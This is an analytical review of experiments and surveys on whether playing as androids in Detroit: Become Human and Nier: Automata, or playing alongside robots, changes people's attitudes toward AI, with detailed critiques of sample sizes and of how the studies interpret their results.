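The virtual-reality session was the closest either experiment came to testing whether the game's effects transfer to a different android. Participants put on a headset and met an android that looked much more like a machine than Kara did. It asked them personal questions, such as where they came from, and asked them to choose one of three places to stand. They then imagined having £100 and decided how much of it to give the android to invest. A camera and an audio recorder captured their gestures and speech.

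The two groups did not differ significantly in how close they stood to the android, whether they waved back, whether they copied its movements or how much money they gave it (*d* = 0.32). The researchers suggest that the android looked too mechanical for feelings about Kara to carry over, and that players may respond differently only to androids that resemble the one they controlled. If they are right, those feelings would be even less likely to carry over to a chatbot, which resembles Kara even less. Study 2 could not test this explanation because everyone met the same android. A test would also need some participants to meet an android that looked human.

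The "Stormy Night" group did speak differently from the other group, talking faster, with a less regular rhythm, and using more syllables. Boch and her co-authors also report more pauses and interpret the pattern as deeper thinking. The evidence for the pauses is doubtful because their test value has the opposite sign from the values for the three other increases, which would mean that the group paused less. Fast, irregular speech could just as well come from being excited or still a little shaken after the fight with Todd. These speech measures also don't show whether people thought better of the android.

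### The drowning android and the drowning man

At the end of the session, participants judged moral dilemmas about a shipwreck. In one, a man and an android are struggling in the water, and the man pushes the android back in, so that it drowns. In another, the roles are reversed. Participants gave their answers aloud in the virtual room, with the android as their partner in the task.

People who had played "A Stormy Night" were more likely to say that the android who pushed the man was guilty of a crime (*d* = 0.59, *p* = 0.042). They were no more likely to say the same of the man who pushed the android (*d* = 0.09), and they did not differ significantly in whether they called it murder (*d* = 0.31).

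These dilemmas separate moral agency from moral patiency better than any other measure in the experiments. Blaming the android treats it as a moral agent, which can do wrong, while blaming the man for drowning it treats it as a moral patient, which can be wronged. Taken at face value, the chapter made androids seem more capable of doing wrong but no more capable of being wronged, which is nearly the opposite of what the story's writers seem to want. One possible reason is that the players had just seen an android fight a man, and some may have had Kara shoot him, so android violence would have been fresh in their minds.

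This result is weak evidence, however. It would not be statistically significant after correcting for three dilemma comparisons, and the more experienced players were again all in one group. The researchers also did not test whether the gap for the guilty android was larger than the gap for the guilty man. As in Study 1, finding a significant gap in one case but not the other does not establish that the two gaps differ.

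The researchers also describe the result as a "moral asymmetry," in which people hold androids to human standards while denying them full moral agency. To support that, they would have to report how many participants blamed the android and how many blamed the man, but they report only the differences between the two groups of players. Those differences don't show whether most people in both groups considered drowning an android a crime or almost nobody did. The researchers also suggest that players may have seen the android's act as a justified attempt to save itself, but this explanation conflicts with the finding, because people who thought so should have blamed it less.

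### What 25 people per group can detect

Many of Study 2's results are null, and it would be easy to conclude that the game doesn't affect views on autonomy, treatment or trust. The size of the groups does not allow that. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with an ordinary two-tailed test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

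The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With 25 people in each group, the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect is a *d* of about 0.8. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group, nearly 16 times as many as they had. Study 1's groups were even smaller, so a comparison between them could reliably detect only a *d* of almost 1 or more.

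If "A Stormy Night" shifted an attitude by 0.2 standard deviations more than "Fugitives," an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in ten. For autonomy, for example, the estimated gap was 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. "A Stormy Night" could therefore have made people somewhat less willing to grant androids autonomy, or much more willing.

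Boch and her co-authors calculated Bayes factors for four of the items that came close to significance. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and a value of 1 means they fit both equally well. The four values lie between 1.1 and 1.6, so the data hardly favour either. The researchers suggest that some of these items might have become significant in a larger sample. That could have happened if the gaps had stayed the same size, but they might also have shrunk.

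Small groups also inflate the positive results. With 25 people per group, a difference can reach two-tailed significance only if it is at least 0.57 standard deviations. If the chapter's true effect on openness to android partners were 0.2 standard deviations, even the smallest significant estimate would be almost three times too large. The figures of 0.71 to 0.88 for companionship are therefore probably too high, even if the chapter caused part of the difference.

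### Two summaries of the same results

The dissertation's main text and the manuscript's abstract give different impressions of these experiments. In the main text, Boch reports stronger emotional connections with AI, more positive attitudes toward AI as a companion, and greater willingness to hold AI morally responsible. She concludes that narrative games "can be a powerful tool for shaping public perceptions of AI."

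In the abstract, she and her co-authors are more cautious. They write that identifying with Kara did not consistently lead to more trust, mimicry or changed moral judgments, and that games like this do not bring about broad changes in beliefs about AI. This fits the data better. The emotional connection described in the main text, for instance, was with Kara. Calling it a connection "with AI" assumes that feelings about Kara transfer to AI in general, which the experiments were meant to test.

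Even the abstract overstates the findings in places. In it, the researchers write that "participants who played as an AI avatar" were more open to android carers, which wrongly implies that other participants had not played as one. They also repeat the claim about consciousness. In their conclusion, they attribute changes on caregiving and machine consciousness to both studies, although Study 2's result for child carers was not significant and they report no question on consciousness from that study. Elsewhere in the discussion, they write that they have no strong evidence of a change in attitudes to romantic, sexual or platonic partners, but these are the only attitude items on which Study 2 found a significant difference.

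### A larger experiment that asked a different question

In *To Kill or Not to Kill*, Holl, Steffgen and Melzer (2022) of the University of Luxembourg had 101 people play four chapters of *Detroit* for about 55 minutes and make up to 13 moral decisions, some under time pressure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to play a character introduced as moral, one introduced as immoral, or one with no such introduction.

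Players mostly chose the moral option regardless of how the researchers had introduced the character, and they did so more often under time pressure. *To kill or not to kill* (Holl and Melzer, 2021), a conference abstract about the same experiment, lists a heart-rate monitor, questionnaires on traits such as empathy, and an evaluation of the playing session. It mentions no measure of attitudes to AI.

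If people tend to act decently in this game whatever role they receive, and more so when rushed, as Holl and colleagues' results suggest, then someone playing Kara who hurries upstairs to save Alice is doing what most players would do. This is a further reason not to treat the rescue as evidence of that person's view of androids. Holl and colleagues also randomly assigned about twice as many people as took part in Study 2, and had them play for about twice as long. Asking them a few questions about AI before and after they played would have tested attitude change better than either of the Kara experiments did, although the study would still have needed a group who played something else.

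## What do players do and say outside the laboratory?

Most people who play *Detroit* play it at home, over many hours, and control all three androids. Researchers have interviewed these players, surveyed them online and analysed the choices the game records. Quantic Dream has also questioned them through Chloe, the android in the main menu. This evidence covers far more people than Boch's two experiments, and these players were playing as they normally would. But most of it concerns how players treat fictional androids, and nobody compared these players with similar people who had never played.

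### Why players say they chose as they did

*I Don't Want To Shoot The Android* (Arrambide, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 players using interviews and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard measure of how much weight a person gives to concerns such as harm, fairness, loyalty and authority. According to Lagrange's summary in *Individualized Communal Experience* (2023), the study found that players apply their own moral intuitions to decisions in the game, and that how much they care about the characters also affects their choices.

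On that account, players' morals shape their choices in the game. Someone who hates cruelty will probably spare an android, and would have hated cruelty just as much without playing. This supports Cobb's argument that players bring their existing attitudes into their decisions. It doesn't show whether the game changed anyone's view of real AI, because the study examined decisions inside the game and the questionnaire has no items about machines.

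Lagrange objects that the researchers overlooked a conflict in many of the dilemmas, where the moral option is often bad for the player's own character. Her example of an immoral choice is taking a bus ticket and lying about it. A player who does this for Kara may think theft is wrong but care more about getting her to safety.

Craig, Edwards and Edwards studied this kind of attachment in *But They're My Avatar* (2020) by interviewing players about why they acted as they did. Lagrange reports 18 participants. Players repeatedly mentioned strategy and the emotions they saw, or failed to see, in their android. In *Robots, AI, Automation, and Those Who Define Them*, Craig (2021) recalls that players worried about their characters but also planned around how they thought events would unfold in real life, or did whatever they thought the plot required.

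One participant killed another android for spare parts to keep their own character alive. The player explained that the other robot was a machine and could not feel emotion or pain, so "it didn't really matter that I was taking their parts."

This player wanted one android to survive and treated another as a supply of parts. Players can evidently care about an avatar without caring about other androids in the same story, which makes it harder to assume that their concern extends to chatbots. The player also kept a belief from outside the game, that machines feel nothing, though the story's writers assume the opposite. A single quotation can't show how common that was, but it is the closest thing to a belief about machines in either set of interviews. Both sets dealt with choices in the game, and neither measured attitudes to real AI.

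Craig thinks *Detroit* can prompt a conversation about robot ethics and labour, which it could do without changing anyone's mind.

### Counting everyone's choices

After each chapter, *Detroit* displays a flowchart of the paths the player took, with the percentage of other players who made each choice. Holl and Melzer (2021), in *Moral Minds in Gaming*, used these worldwide statistics instead of recruiting participants. They classed about 73% of the game's decisions as morally relevant, and many of these involved harm or authority. Players tended to choose the moral option. They did so more often under time pressure, which agrees with the laboratory experiment by Holl and colleagues. They also did so more often when nonhuman characters were involved.

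The last result may not reflect sympathy for androids in particular, because it compares different scenes. The writers mostly cast androids as victims, so the decent option in a scene with an android is often to spare someone helpless. Players might be just as gentle with a helpless human. To find out, a researcher would need two versions of the same dilemma, one with a human in danger and one with an android.

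World statistics also don't show who made each choice. If 80% of players spare one android and 80% spare another, the same people may have spared both, or up to 40% of players may have spared only one. Lagrange adds that outsiders don't know how the figures behind the flowcharts are processed, so it is unclear whether they include people playing for the second or third time. Her own survey suggests that this could matter a great deal. Like the interviews, *Moral Minds in Gaming* covers only conduct inside the game.

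### What fans do the second time

Lagrange recruited 430 people through *Detroit* forums on Reddit and Facebook and through her own Twitter account, and analysed the responses of the 268 who completed her questionnaire. Their average age was 23, and 137 were women, 103 men and 21 non-binary. When asked how they had made their choices the first time they played, they rated doing what they would do themselves highest, at an average of 5.50 on a scale from 0 to 7. Helping a favourite character came next, at 4.50. Making the worst possible choice to see what would happen averaged 1.00.

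She also asked about three specific decisions. Kara can be close to Alice or distant from her, and Markus can lead a peaceful or a violent revolution. Connor has to decide whether to shoot a Chloe, an android of the same model as the one in the menu, at her inventor's home. The table shows what participants chose the first time and how many of those who replayed the game chose differently the second time.

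| Decision | First playthrough | Chose differently on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Kara and Alice | 97% close | 71% |
| Markus's revolution | 84% peaceful | 26% |
| Connor and Chloe | 88% did not shoot | 44% |

Most players who changed their choices about Alice or Chloe switched to the harsher option. Of the 92 people who changed their decision about Chloe, at most 28 had shot her the first time, so at least 64 spared her at first and shot her when they replayed. By the same reasoning, at least 136 of the 202 replayers who remembered both choices went from close to Alice to distant from her.

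These fans had probably not stopped caring, since they replayed mainly out of curiosity. 71% wanted to find parts of the flowchart they had missed, and 40% wanted to see what happened if characters died. Their second playthrough alone would make them seem cold toward a frightened child. Their first is probably a better guide to their feelings, because they say they made the choices they would make themselves, but this is still a self-report about how they treated fictional characters.

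Lagrange also asked survey participants how far they had felt "in the shoes of" each android. She calls this empathy, and it is close to identification. Connor scored 5.61, Markus 4.92 and Kara 4.84, with a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between Connor and Kara. Lagrange suggests that Connor may appeal because he can either become deviant or remain a machine, or because he is the only white male protagonist, while the writers define Kara mostly by caring for others. Everyone in Boch's experiments played as Kara, the character these fans identified with least. Playing as Connor might have produced stronger identification, but players spend much of his story hunting androids, so they might learn something quite different from it.

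Three questions were about life after the game. On the same scale from 0 to 7, participants averaged 2.57 for picturing a map of their own choices when making important decisions, 2.84 for seeing their options more clearly, and 3.51 for wishing they had chosen differently. Lagrange, who had the Proteus effect in mind, considers the results mixed because individual answers varied widely. None of the questions concerns AI, so the answers don't show whether players' attitudes toward it changed.

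Her comparison of people who had and had not replayed the game contains an error. She reports *p*-values below 0.001 for all three questions, but both groups averaged 2.57 on one of them, and no test for a difference between identical averages could give such a low value. The largest gap was on seeing options more clearly, where the 47 people who had not replayed averaged 3.21 and the others 2.76. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*d* of about 0.2) in groups this small.

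One item in Lagrange's questionnaire addressed changed attitudes more directly, asking participants to say in their own words whether the game had made them more sensitive about certain issues, and which. The question did not suggest any issues, so participants could have named AI, racism, domestic violence or none. Her paper does not report the answers. They would show which lessons fans believe they learned, although people are often poor judges of what has changed their minds.

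Lagrange acknowledges a clear bias toward fans of the game. Participants rated their immersion at 6.49 out of 7, and 83% had replayed the game, five times on average. People who quit early rarely join a forum about it. Grīnberga (2023), in *Spēlētāju viedoklis par cilvēka-androīda komunikāciju videospēlē*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Latvia, analysed the story and surveyed players from similar communities on Facebook and Reddit about how humans and androids communicate in it. The survey asked about the game's portrayal of androids, so a favourable opinion could be praise for the writing and need not imply any view of real AI.

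Home play is also more sociable than a laboratory session. In Lagrange's sample, 36% had watched someone else's playthrough online and 31% had played while friends watched. People who had replayed the game were more involved in online communities, although she can't tell which came first. If a fan's view of AI changed, the cause might have been an argument on Reddit. A laboratory experiment excludes such social influences, so it can isolate the effect of playing more easily, but it may miss part of how a popular game affects opinion.

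### Chloe's questionnaire

Chloe's questions reach people who would never join a forum or volunteer for a study. Quantic Dream divides the 13 questions into ten that reveal nothing about the plot, two that players can answer only after finishing the game, and one that also requires Kara to have been present in a late chapter called "Crossroads." Chloe asks the same question on three successive visits to the menu. If the player ignores it each time, she moves on to another, but the player can still answer the earlier question through a separate menu.

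The table shows CGMagazine's figures, which come from journalists and video makers with early copies, next to the figures GamingPH recorded in June 2018. Only some of the questions are about machines.

| Answer | Before release | 21 June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Would consider a relationship with a human-looking android | 63% | 65% |
| Would let an android look after their children | 50% | 50% |
| Would accept emergency surgery by a machine | 79% | 73% |
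| Think technology could become a threat to mankind | 79% | 72% |
| Would take pen and paper to a desert island | about 25% | 21% |
| Would take a games console to a desert island | 16% | 12% |

The desert-island question is a useful check because nothing in *Detroit* should make anyone less likely to choose pen and paper. Yet that answer fell by about four percentage points, and the console fell by four as well. A different mix of respondents can evidently produce changes more than half as large as the falls on surgery and threat.

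CGMagazine also reports that only 17% of the early respondents had found a moment in the game that resonated with them personally. Lagrange's fans, by contrast, rated empathy for the characters at 6.28 out of 7 as a reason for enjoying the game. The two questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but a researcher's idea of how deeply *Detroit* moves people would depend heavily on which group they surveyed.

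The questionnaire can't measure an effect of playing because respondents are self-selected, their attitudes weren't measured beforehand, and they answer at different points in the story. After an hour of play, one person may tell Chloe that machines could become conscious, while another may say so after the credits, and the published percentages combine them. Chloe asks the questions from the menu, and players who free her at the end no longer find her there on later visits. If they left some questions unanswered, the totals may underrepresent the players most sympathetic to her.

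Chloe herself may also influence the answers, because it is awkward to tell an android that you would never trust one with your children. Plugged In's review *Detroit* describes her asking whether she and the player might have become friends, and the reviewer found that these short conversations added an emotional connection to the game's themes. Players can also see how others answered, according to Destructoid's *One spoiler-free tip for Detroit*, so some may adjust later answers toward the majority. Nobody has measured either influence. A researcher could do so by giving some players the same questions as plain text, without Chloe or other players' answers.

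Warmth toward androids and worry about technology were both common among the people who answered, and many held both views if the same people answered both questions. In that case, at least 37% of the June respondents were open to a relationship with an android and also thought that technology could threaten mankind. That is more than half of those open to such a relationship. Among the journalists and video makers, the overlap was at least 42%, or two-thirds of those open to a relationship.

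The two attitudes could still be related. The June figures would also fit if 57% of the people open to a relationship saw a threat and everyone else in the sample did too. In that case, people fond of androids would be much less worried than the rest, even though both fondness and worry were common. Only individual answers could settle this, and the published results are totals. The threat question is also broad. It covers "technology," which includes nuclear weapons, and what could happen, so a person can say yes without expecting an AI to escape human control.

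Quantic Dream could learn much more from the same questionnaire by randomly assigning each player to get Chloe's question about machine consciousness either before the first chapter or after the last. The players asked at the start would act as a control group for those asked at the end. Dropout would be less of a problem than in most games. David Cage, the game's director, says in an interview quoted by Lagrange that more than 75% of players finish the studio's games, compared with 15% to 20% across the industry. The comparison should include only players in both groups who eventually finished the game. It would show how the whole game affects this one belief, but not whether a story without androids would have the same effect.

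### When Chloe asks to leave

In Quantic Dream's account, Cage explains how the team made Chloe seem aware. Late in development, they realised the menu could read the console's clock and the player's country, so they wrote lines for occasions such as Christmas and the Fourth of July. They then made her respond to how long the player had been away and what they had done in the story. He describes the result as an emulation of "some form of 'consciousness'", achieved by adding conditions that trigger more recorded lines. The actress Gabrielle Hersh supplied Chloe's face, and Barbara Scaff performed the menu scenes.

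Chloe is therefore closer than Kara to the AI systems that people actually use, because her apparent awareness comes from software responding to the player, though that software is far simpler than a modern chatbot. According to Twinfinite, she asks to be let go after the story ends. The player can agree, or keep her and have her memory erased.

A "large majority" of players let Chloe go, according to Quantic Dream, which gives no percentage. Cage takes this as proof that the team had given players an emotional stake in her. That is a reasonable conclusion about the scene, but the choice is much weaker evidence that players think software can be wronged. They had just finished a long story about androids winning or losing their freedom, and the only alternative was to wipe the memory of a character who had been friendly to them throughout. As far as they knew, freeing her also had no downside.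 A player who regards Chloe as a set of recordings can still choose the kinder ending, just as a reader can hope that a fictional character survives.

After players freed Chloe, she did not return to the menu, and many complained. Guillaume de Fondaumière, Quantic Dream's co-chief executive, ran a Twitter poll about it, and around the E3 games fair in June 2018 the company announced that the next update would let players get a new Chloe. A Destructoid writer, who had freed her as most players did, wrote "What?" in response to the news.

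Gavia Baker-Whitelaw was harsher in the Daily Dot's *'Detroit: Become Human' promises to let players keep a robot slave if they want*. She argued that the whole story compares androids to slaves, and that by freeing Chloe the player admits to having owned one. The consequence is mild, an empty menu, but some players would not accept even that. In her view, they had missed the point of the game, and Quantic Dream should not have treated their complaint as a customer-service request. She saw this as an example of how stories about sentient robots can backfire by letting the audience enjoy both owning an android and liberating one.

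Her criticism identifies a limit of the original choice, which could not test whether players would give anything up for an android. But she infers the motives of the people who complained, and nobody appears to have asked them. Some may have wanted a servant back, while others may have missed a character they liked or found the empty menu dull. It is also unknown how many people complained. A small share of a large audience can still fill a forum, and the people who answer an executive's Twitter poll are also self-selected.

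Cage describes the update as a way for Chloe to come back after a while, which would suit a player who thinks of her as a friend who left and might choose to visit. But Destructoid and Baker-Whitelaw both report that the announcement offered a *new* Chloe, another android of the same model. Anyone who freed the original because they believed she could be wronged would have the same reason not to acquire a replacement. The share of players who freed Chloe and then accepted a replacement would be better evidence of their view of androids than the fact that a large majority let the first one go.

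## Do Nier: Automata and machine companions have the same effect?

In *Detroit*, players spend most of the story on the androids' side. In *Nier: Automata*, they start by destroying machines and learn only later what those machines felt. Players therefore begin close to the sceptic's position, which makes the game a harder test of whether play can change minds. No experiment appears to have measured attitudes to AI in *Nier*'s players. The available evidence is one relevant survey and a few players' own accounts, along with many scholarly interpretations that offer hypotheses about players but no measurements. Researchers have also run experiments on people who play alongside a machine or a game character instead of controlling an android.

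### Destroying machines as 2B

*Nier*'s story has five parts, routes A to E. In route A, the player controls 2B, who fights alongside 9S. *Of Dying Machines and Grievable Digital Lives* (Gmeinbauer and Polak-Rottmann, 2021) describes their enemies as looking like "walking tin cans with eyes." The androids call them targets and weapons. Some of the machines have begun to wear clothes, found kingdoms and practise religions, but when they speak, 9S tells 2B not to listen: "They don't have a heart. They simply imitate human language."

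People say much the same about chatbots. A player who identifies with 2B, or gets absorbed in her mission, should therefore become less willing to believe that machines have feelings, though perhaps fonder of androids. The Proteus effect should also make the player more reserved and obedient, like 2B. A researcher who stopped the game after an hour might find that it had reduced sympathy for machines.

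Doubts begin before the route ends. The androids come across machines imitating sex and child-rearing, which then join together and give birth to Adam, a machine who looks human and bleeds. Vice's *the uncomfortable humanity of the robots that inhabit nier automata* describes how its writer was working out a snarky tweet when the sight of a robot mumbling "child" over an empty cradle made him sad. In the route's last scenes, 2B herself wonders what separates the machines from androids, since both have a will and feelings.

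### Hearing the machines as 9S

After the credits, the story starts again. For a few minutes, the player controls a small, clumsy machine that tries to revive its broken brother by pouring oil over him. The player then repeats the events of route A as 9S, who can hack into machines and hear their thoughts. He discovers that humans died out thousands of years ago, and that a few androids have hidden this so the others will have a reason to fight.

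This replay should increase the player's sense of responsibility most. The player has already killed these machines once in ignorance and now has to kill them again knowing what they feel. Players tend to feel guiltier about opponents whose background they know, and route B gives the machines' background. But players also have a good excuse, because they can't refuse to fight and still see the rest of the story. According to Kotaku Australia, some of the game's 26 endings are gags in which walking away from a simple fight ends the story immediately.

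Absorbed players should also pick up the story's implication that something can look like a tin can, and sound to an expert like a mere imitation, and still have feelings. That belief doesn't depend on a human face, so it could carry over to a chatbot more easily than sympathy for Kara. It might also weaken the idea that humans are special. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We don't deserve this planet, the robots of Nier* takes the game's question to be why people think they are more than machines just because they feel love or pain.

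Still, the developers rely heavily on human traits to win sympathy. Adam has a human body, and he, his brother Eve, 2B and 9S shed red blood in their death scenes, although androids and machines don't usually bleed in the game. The sad machines are sad about familiar things, a child or a brother. *Of Cyborgs and Cats* (2024) argues that the story puts humanity back at the centre, although it has no human characters, because the machines spend so much of it trying to work out what being human means. A player could learn to care about machines that behave like a family without coming to care about software that answers emails.

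### Losing 2B and giving up the save file

For most of routes A and B, death is a minor setback, because an android who dies gets a new body and reloads its memories. Then the base that stores those memories is destroyed, and a virus infects 2B. The player has to walk her to a place where she won't infect anyone else, while she loses the ability to run, to fight, and finally to see and hear properly. Gmeinbauer and Polak-Rottmann connect her death to the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that people grieve only for what they recognise as a life. If that applies to players, those who mourn 2B have accepted, at least within the story, that an android can be alive, though people also mourn characters in novels without believing that they exist.

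In routes C and D, the player switches between 9S, who now wants to destroy every machine, and A2. Once the player has completed both, the androids' support drones, called Pods, ask whether the player wants 2B, 9S and A2 to survive. Saying yes starts route E, in which the player steers a cursor through the closing credits and shoots at the developers' names, which fire back. Winning alone is almost impossible. According to White (2025), in *How 2B[?]*, after four failures the player gets a rescue offer bearing another player's name, and accepting it brings six extra cursors. Each cursor carries a real player's profile, though nobody controls it live. When the player beats the credits, the Pods rebuild the three androids, and the player may give up all their saved progress to send help to someone else.

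Unlike freeing Chloe in *Detroit*, this choice requires players to give up something real, but it is less clear whom the sacrifice is for. PlatinumGames describes the person being rescued as "a total stranger." A critic in Bullet Points Monthly's *Back and Forth on Nier* (2017) took the scene as a sincere statement that people need help to get through life. A player on Giant Bomb described repaying a favour, partly out of guilt at having watched helpers' data disappear whenever a helper was hit. If people adjust their beliefs to match their actions, players like these should feel more obliged to other people afterwards but see machines no differently.

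White disagrees with the critic Michael Saba, who also thinks players make the sacrifice for a real human. White sees it as the end of a long struggle on the androids' behalf, and argues that a player who refuses leaves them trapped in their cycle of violence. But the Pods have already rebuilt the androids by the time the player decides, which counts against this reading. A better argument for White's side is that the stranger will use the help to save their own copies of 2B, 9S and A2, so a player could be making the sacrifice for those androids. The developers could test which motive matters by randomly showing players a prompt about either the stranger or the stranger's androids.

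### What Nier's players report

The only figures here on *Nier*'s players come from a survey about games in general. Whitby, Deterding and Iacovides (2019), in *One of the baddies all along*, asked people from gaming groups on Reddit and Facebook to describe moments in games that had challenged their perspective. They received 132 examples from 101 players, covering 88 games. *Nier: Automata* came up five times, second only to the puzzle game *The Witness*, with six.

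The researchers found 55 changes in players' beliefs, approach or behaviour. Even among moments that players had picked out as memorable, about two-thirds of the changes (36) concerned only games, such as playing more cautiously. The other 19 affected players' lives outside games.

One of the 19 came from a 23-year-old *Nier* player, who believed that the game's shifts of perspective had made them "a more compassionate person." Route B should have this kind of effect, and the player attributes it to the right feature. But this is one person's impression, and the player doesn't say in the published quotation whether the compassion extends to machines. Whitby and colleagues also asked respondents only for moments that had challenged them, so people who finished *Nier* unmoved had no reason to mention it.

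Gmeinbauer and Polak-Rottmann cite blog posts by several Japanese players, who say the game made them think about whether machines or androids are human, the value of life, and what it means to live freely. One player writes in a post's title that finishing the game made them want to be more like a human. Another player's post is titled "They kill each other even though they are not alive," which suggests that this player was moved enough to write about the androids but still regarded them as lifeless.

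Players' attachment to the characters may also extend to the people who made the game rather than to AI. *2B or Not 2B Alone*, an honours thesis by Hernandez, traces players' one-sided emotional bonds from the characters to fan communities, and then to the game's creators and voice actors.

Scholars disagree about what the game teaches. Gmeinbauer and Polak-Rottmann think it is mainly about how soldiers come to see enemies as things. Walesa (2020), in *A struggle in the search for meaning*, similarly argues that the developers keep humanizing and dehumanizing the enemy so that players will question violence. According to a 2017 essay on the site With A Terrible Fate, the androids' sentience comes from the player. A player who accepted that would have little reason to extend sympathy for the androids to real AI, which has no human player.

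A researcher could test all of these readings by randomly assigning new players to answer questions about real AI before they start, after route A, or after route B. If the close readings are right, sympathy for machines should be noticeably higher after B than after A, and it may dip early in A. The researcher would also need to ask about human enemies in wartime. If those answers changed and the answers about AI didn't, the players would have learned a lesson about war. People who stop at the first credits would have to stay in the analysis.

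### Playing beside a machine

In *Nier: Automata*, the player plays as an android and also has machine companions, such as 9S and the Pods. Experiments on companionship separate the effect of having a machine companion from the effect of playing as a machine, because participants take part as themselves.

In 2025, the University of East Anglia reported a series of experiments with Cozmo, a small box-shaped robot. More than 100 people interacted with it, and half of them were encouraged to play a social game with it first. The psychologist Natalie Wyer and her team then used participants' judgments of timing as an indirect measure. People usually judge the timing of events accurately but make systematic errors when a human action causes the event. Participants made the same errors about Cozmo's actions, but only if they had played the game.

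The effect depended on the kind of contact, since people who dealt with Cozmo purely mechanically didn't show it. The result is therefore narrower than the university's summary, which says that people see robots as more human the more they interact with them. The timing measure is useful because participants would find it hard to guess which errors the researchers hoped for. But the errors concern whether Cozmo seems to act on its own, which is part of being an agent. They don't show whether anyone thought Cozmo could be wronged.

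A study at Imperial College London came closer to that question. Brogan, in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, reports that 244 people aged 18 to 62 played Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch, with another human and an AI agent. The other human threw the agent a fair share of the balls in some rounds and threw only to the participant in others. Participants usually responded to the exclusion by throwing to the agent more, even though they knew it was not a person. Older participants were more likely to notice the unfairness.

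Jianan Zhou and Nejra van Zalk, who led the research, conclude that people tend to treat AI agents as social beings. The behaviour fits that conclusion, but participants may just have been following the rule that everyone gets a turn, or showing disapproval of a rude player. They also lost no money by being kind. A version in which each throw to the agent lost the participant a few pence would show how much its exclusion mattered to them. Zhou and van Zalk also note that people normally talk or type to AI, so a ball game may not represent ordinary use.

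Research on romance with game characters is less relevant to this question than it first appears. *Virtually in love* (Koike, Loughnan and Stanton, 2023) reports three laboratory studies in which 61, 104 and 78 heterosexual women played a romantic game, for about 35 minutes in the first two. Afterwards, the women rated their character on 18 statements, such as whether he could understand how others were feeling. Those who saw him as more human-like tended to find the relationship more authentic (a correlation of about 0.43 across all 243 women), and those who found it more authentic were more likely to want a relationship with him if he were real.

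Positive mood fell on average during play in all three studies, by 0.13 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The researchers also link authenticity to an increase in positive mood, but their result is that women who found the relationship authentic did better than the others, not that mood rose overall.

All the participants played, and the researchers asked about the character only afterwards, so the studies can't show that playing made him seem more human. The characters, Clyde and Chris, are also men in their stories, not machines, so a woman who says that Clyde understands other people's feelings may be describing the plot correctly without believing that the software on her phone understands them.

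The third study did test whether the effects carried over to real life. After playing, each woman talked for five minutes with an attractive man who was working for the researchers. How human or authentic she had found the game romance did not predict how flirtatious, happy or relaxed she seemed with him. With 78 participants, Koike and colleagues could easily have missed a modest link. Still, like the Kara players who met a second android in virtual reality, these women showed no clear sign of transferring feelings from a game character to someone new.

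### Being the machine or being beside it

The table compares these results with those of the two experiments in which people played as Kara.

| Outcome | Playing as an android | Playing beside a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting it | More willing to leave a child with an android, but no group skipped the game | No result reported |
| Seeing it as an agent | More likely to find an android guilty of a crime (weak evidence) | Timing errors like those for human actions, after a social game with Cozmo |
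| Treating it as a patient | No clear difference in how androids should be treated | More throws to an excluded AI agent |
| Believing machines could be conscious | Small rise, with or without the key chapter | No result reported |
| Judging AI dangerous | No significant change | No result reported |

The evidence for companionship is better controlled, because the Cozmo and Cyberball researchers varied what happened between the person and the machine. But they measured participants' immediate reactions to the machine they had just played with. The Kara researchers measured attitudes toward androids and machines in general, which are harder to change and closer to the subject of this report. So the table doesn't show that companionship is more effective. To make the comparison fairer, Wyer's team could have people play with Cozmo and then judge the actions of a different robot.

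None of these studies directly compared playing as a machine with playing alongside one. *Nier* almost allows this comparison, since the player goes through the same events first beside 9S and then as him. But the player is an android both times, and only 9S can hear the machines' thoughts. "A Stormy Night" would work better. A researcher could build a second version in which the player controls Alice, a child whom new players believe to be human, and assign people at random to play as Alice or as Kara, the android who rescues her. Both groups would face the same danger from Todd and see the same courage from Kara. If the people who played as Kara then became more concerned about real AI than those who played as Alice, the difference would come from playing as the machine.

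## Does taking a machine's point of view raise moral concern outside games?

*Detroit* gives the player an android's viewpoint, a story, a human face and a set of choices all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Outside games, researchers have tested the viewpoint more or less by itself. Some asked people to imagine what a machine thinks and feels, which psychologists call perspective taking. Others let people see through a robot's eyes. All the evidence in this section comes from related experiments in which nobody played *Detroit* or *Nier*.

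### An emulation in a factory

*Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) contains the closest test. In the second of its two experiments, 273 American adults read about a future in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software. They then read an article about one of these "emulations," which people had created to work in a factory. The work was unpleasant and psychologically harmful, and people eventually shut the emulation down as obsolete.

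The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They asked 91 people to take the emulation's perspective and imagine how it felt, asked 89 to stay objective and detached, and gave 93 no instruction. Everyone then rated how strongly they had felt six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness, which the researchers averaged into a score for empathic concern. Participants also chose one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the emulation, a measure called self-other overlap. They then rated their moral concern for emulations and answered six questions about prejudice against artificial beings in general. The table shows the averages, all on scales from 1 to 7.

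| Measure | Take its perspective | No instruction | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Prejudice against artificial beings | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

People who took the emulation's perspective felt more for it than people who stayed objective (*d* of about 0.36), but they were no more morally concerned about emulations. They were slightly less prejudiced, but chance could easily explain the difference. With about 90 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects with a *d* of about 0.4 or more, so it could have missed a small benefit.

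Most of the gap in empathy arose because people told to stay objective felt less empathy than people given no instruction. Ladak and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments with human targets that found the same thing. People who read a sad story usually imagine the victim's feelings without being asked, and players of "A Stormy Night" presumably do too.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about games. Everyone read the same article, so it can't show whether reading the article changed moral concern, which is closer to the question of whether Kara's story changes players' minds.

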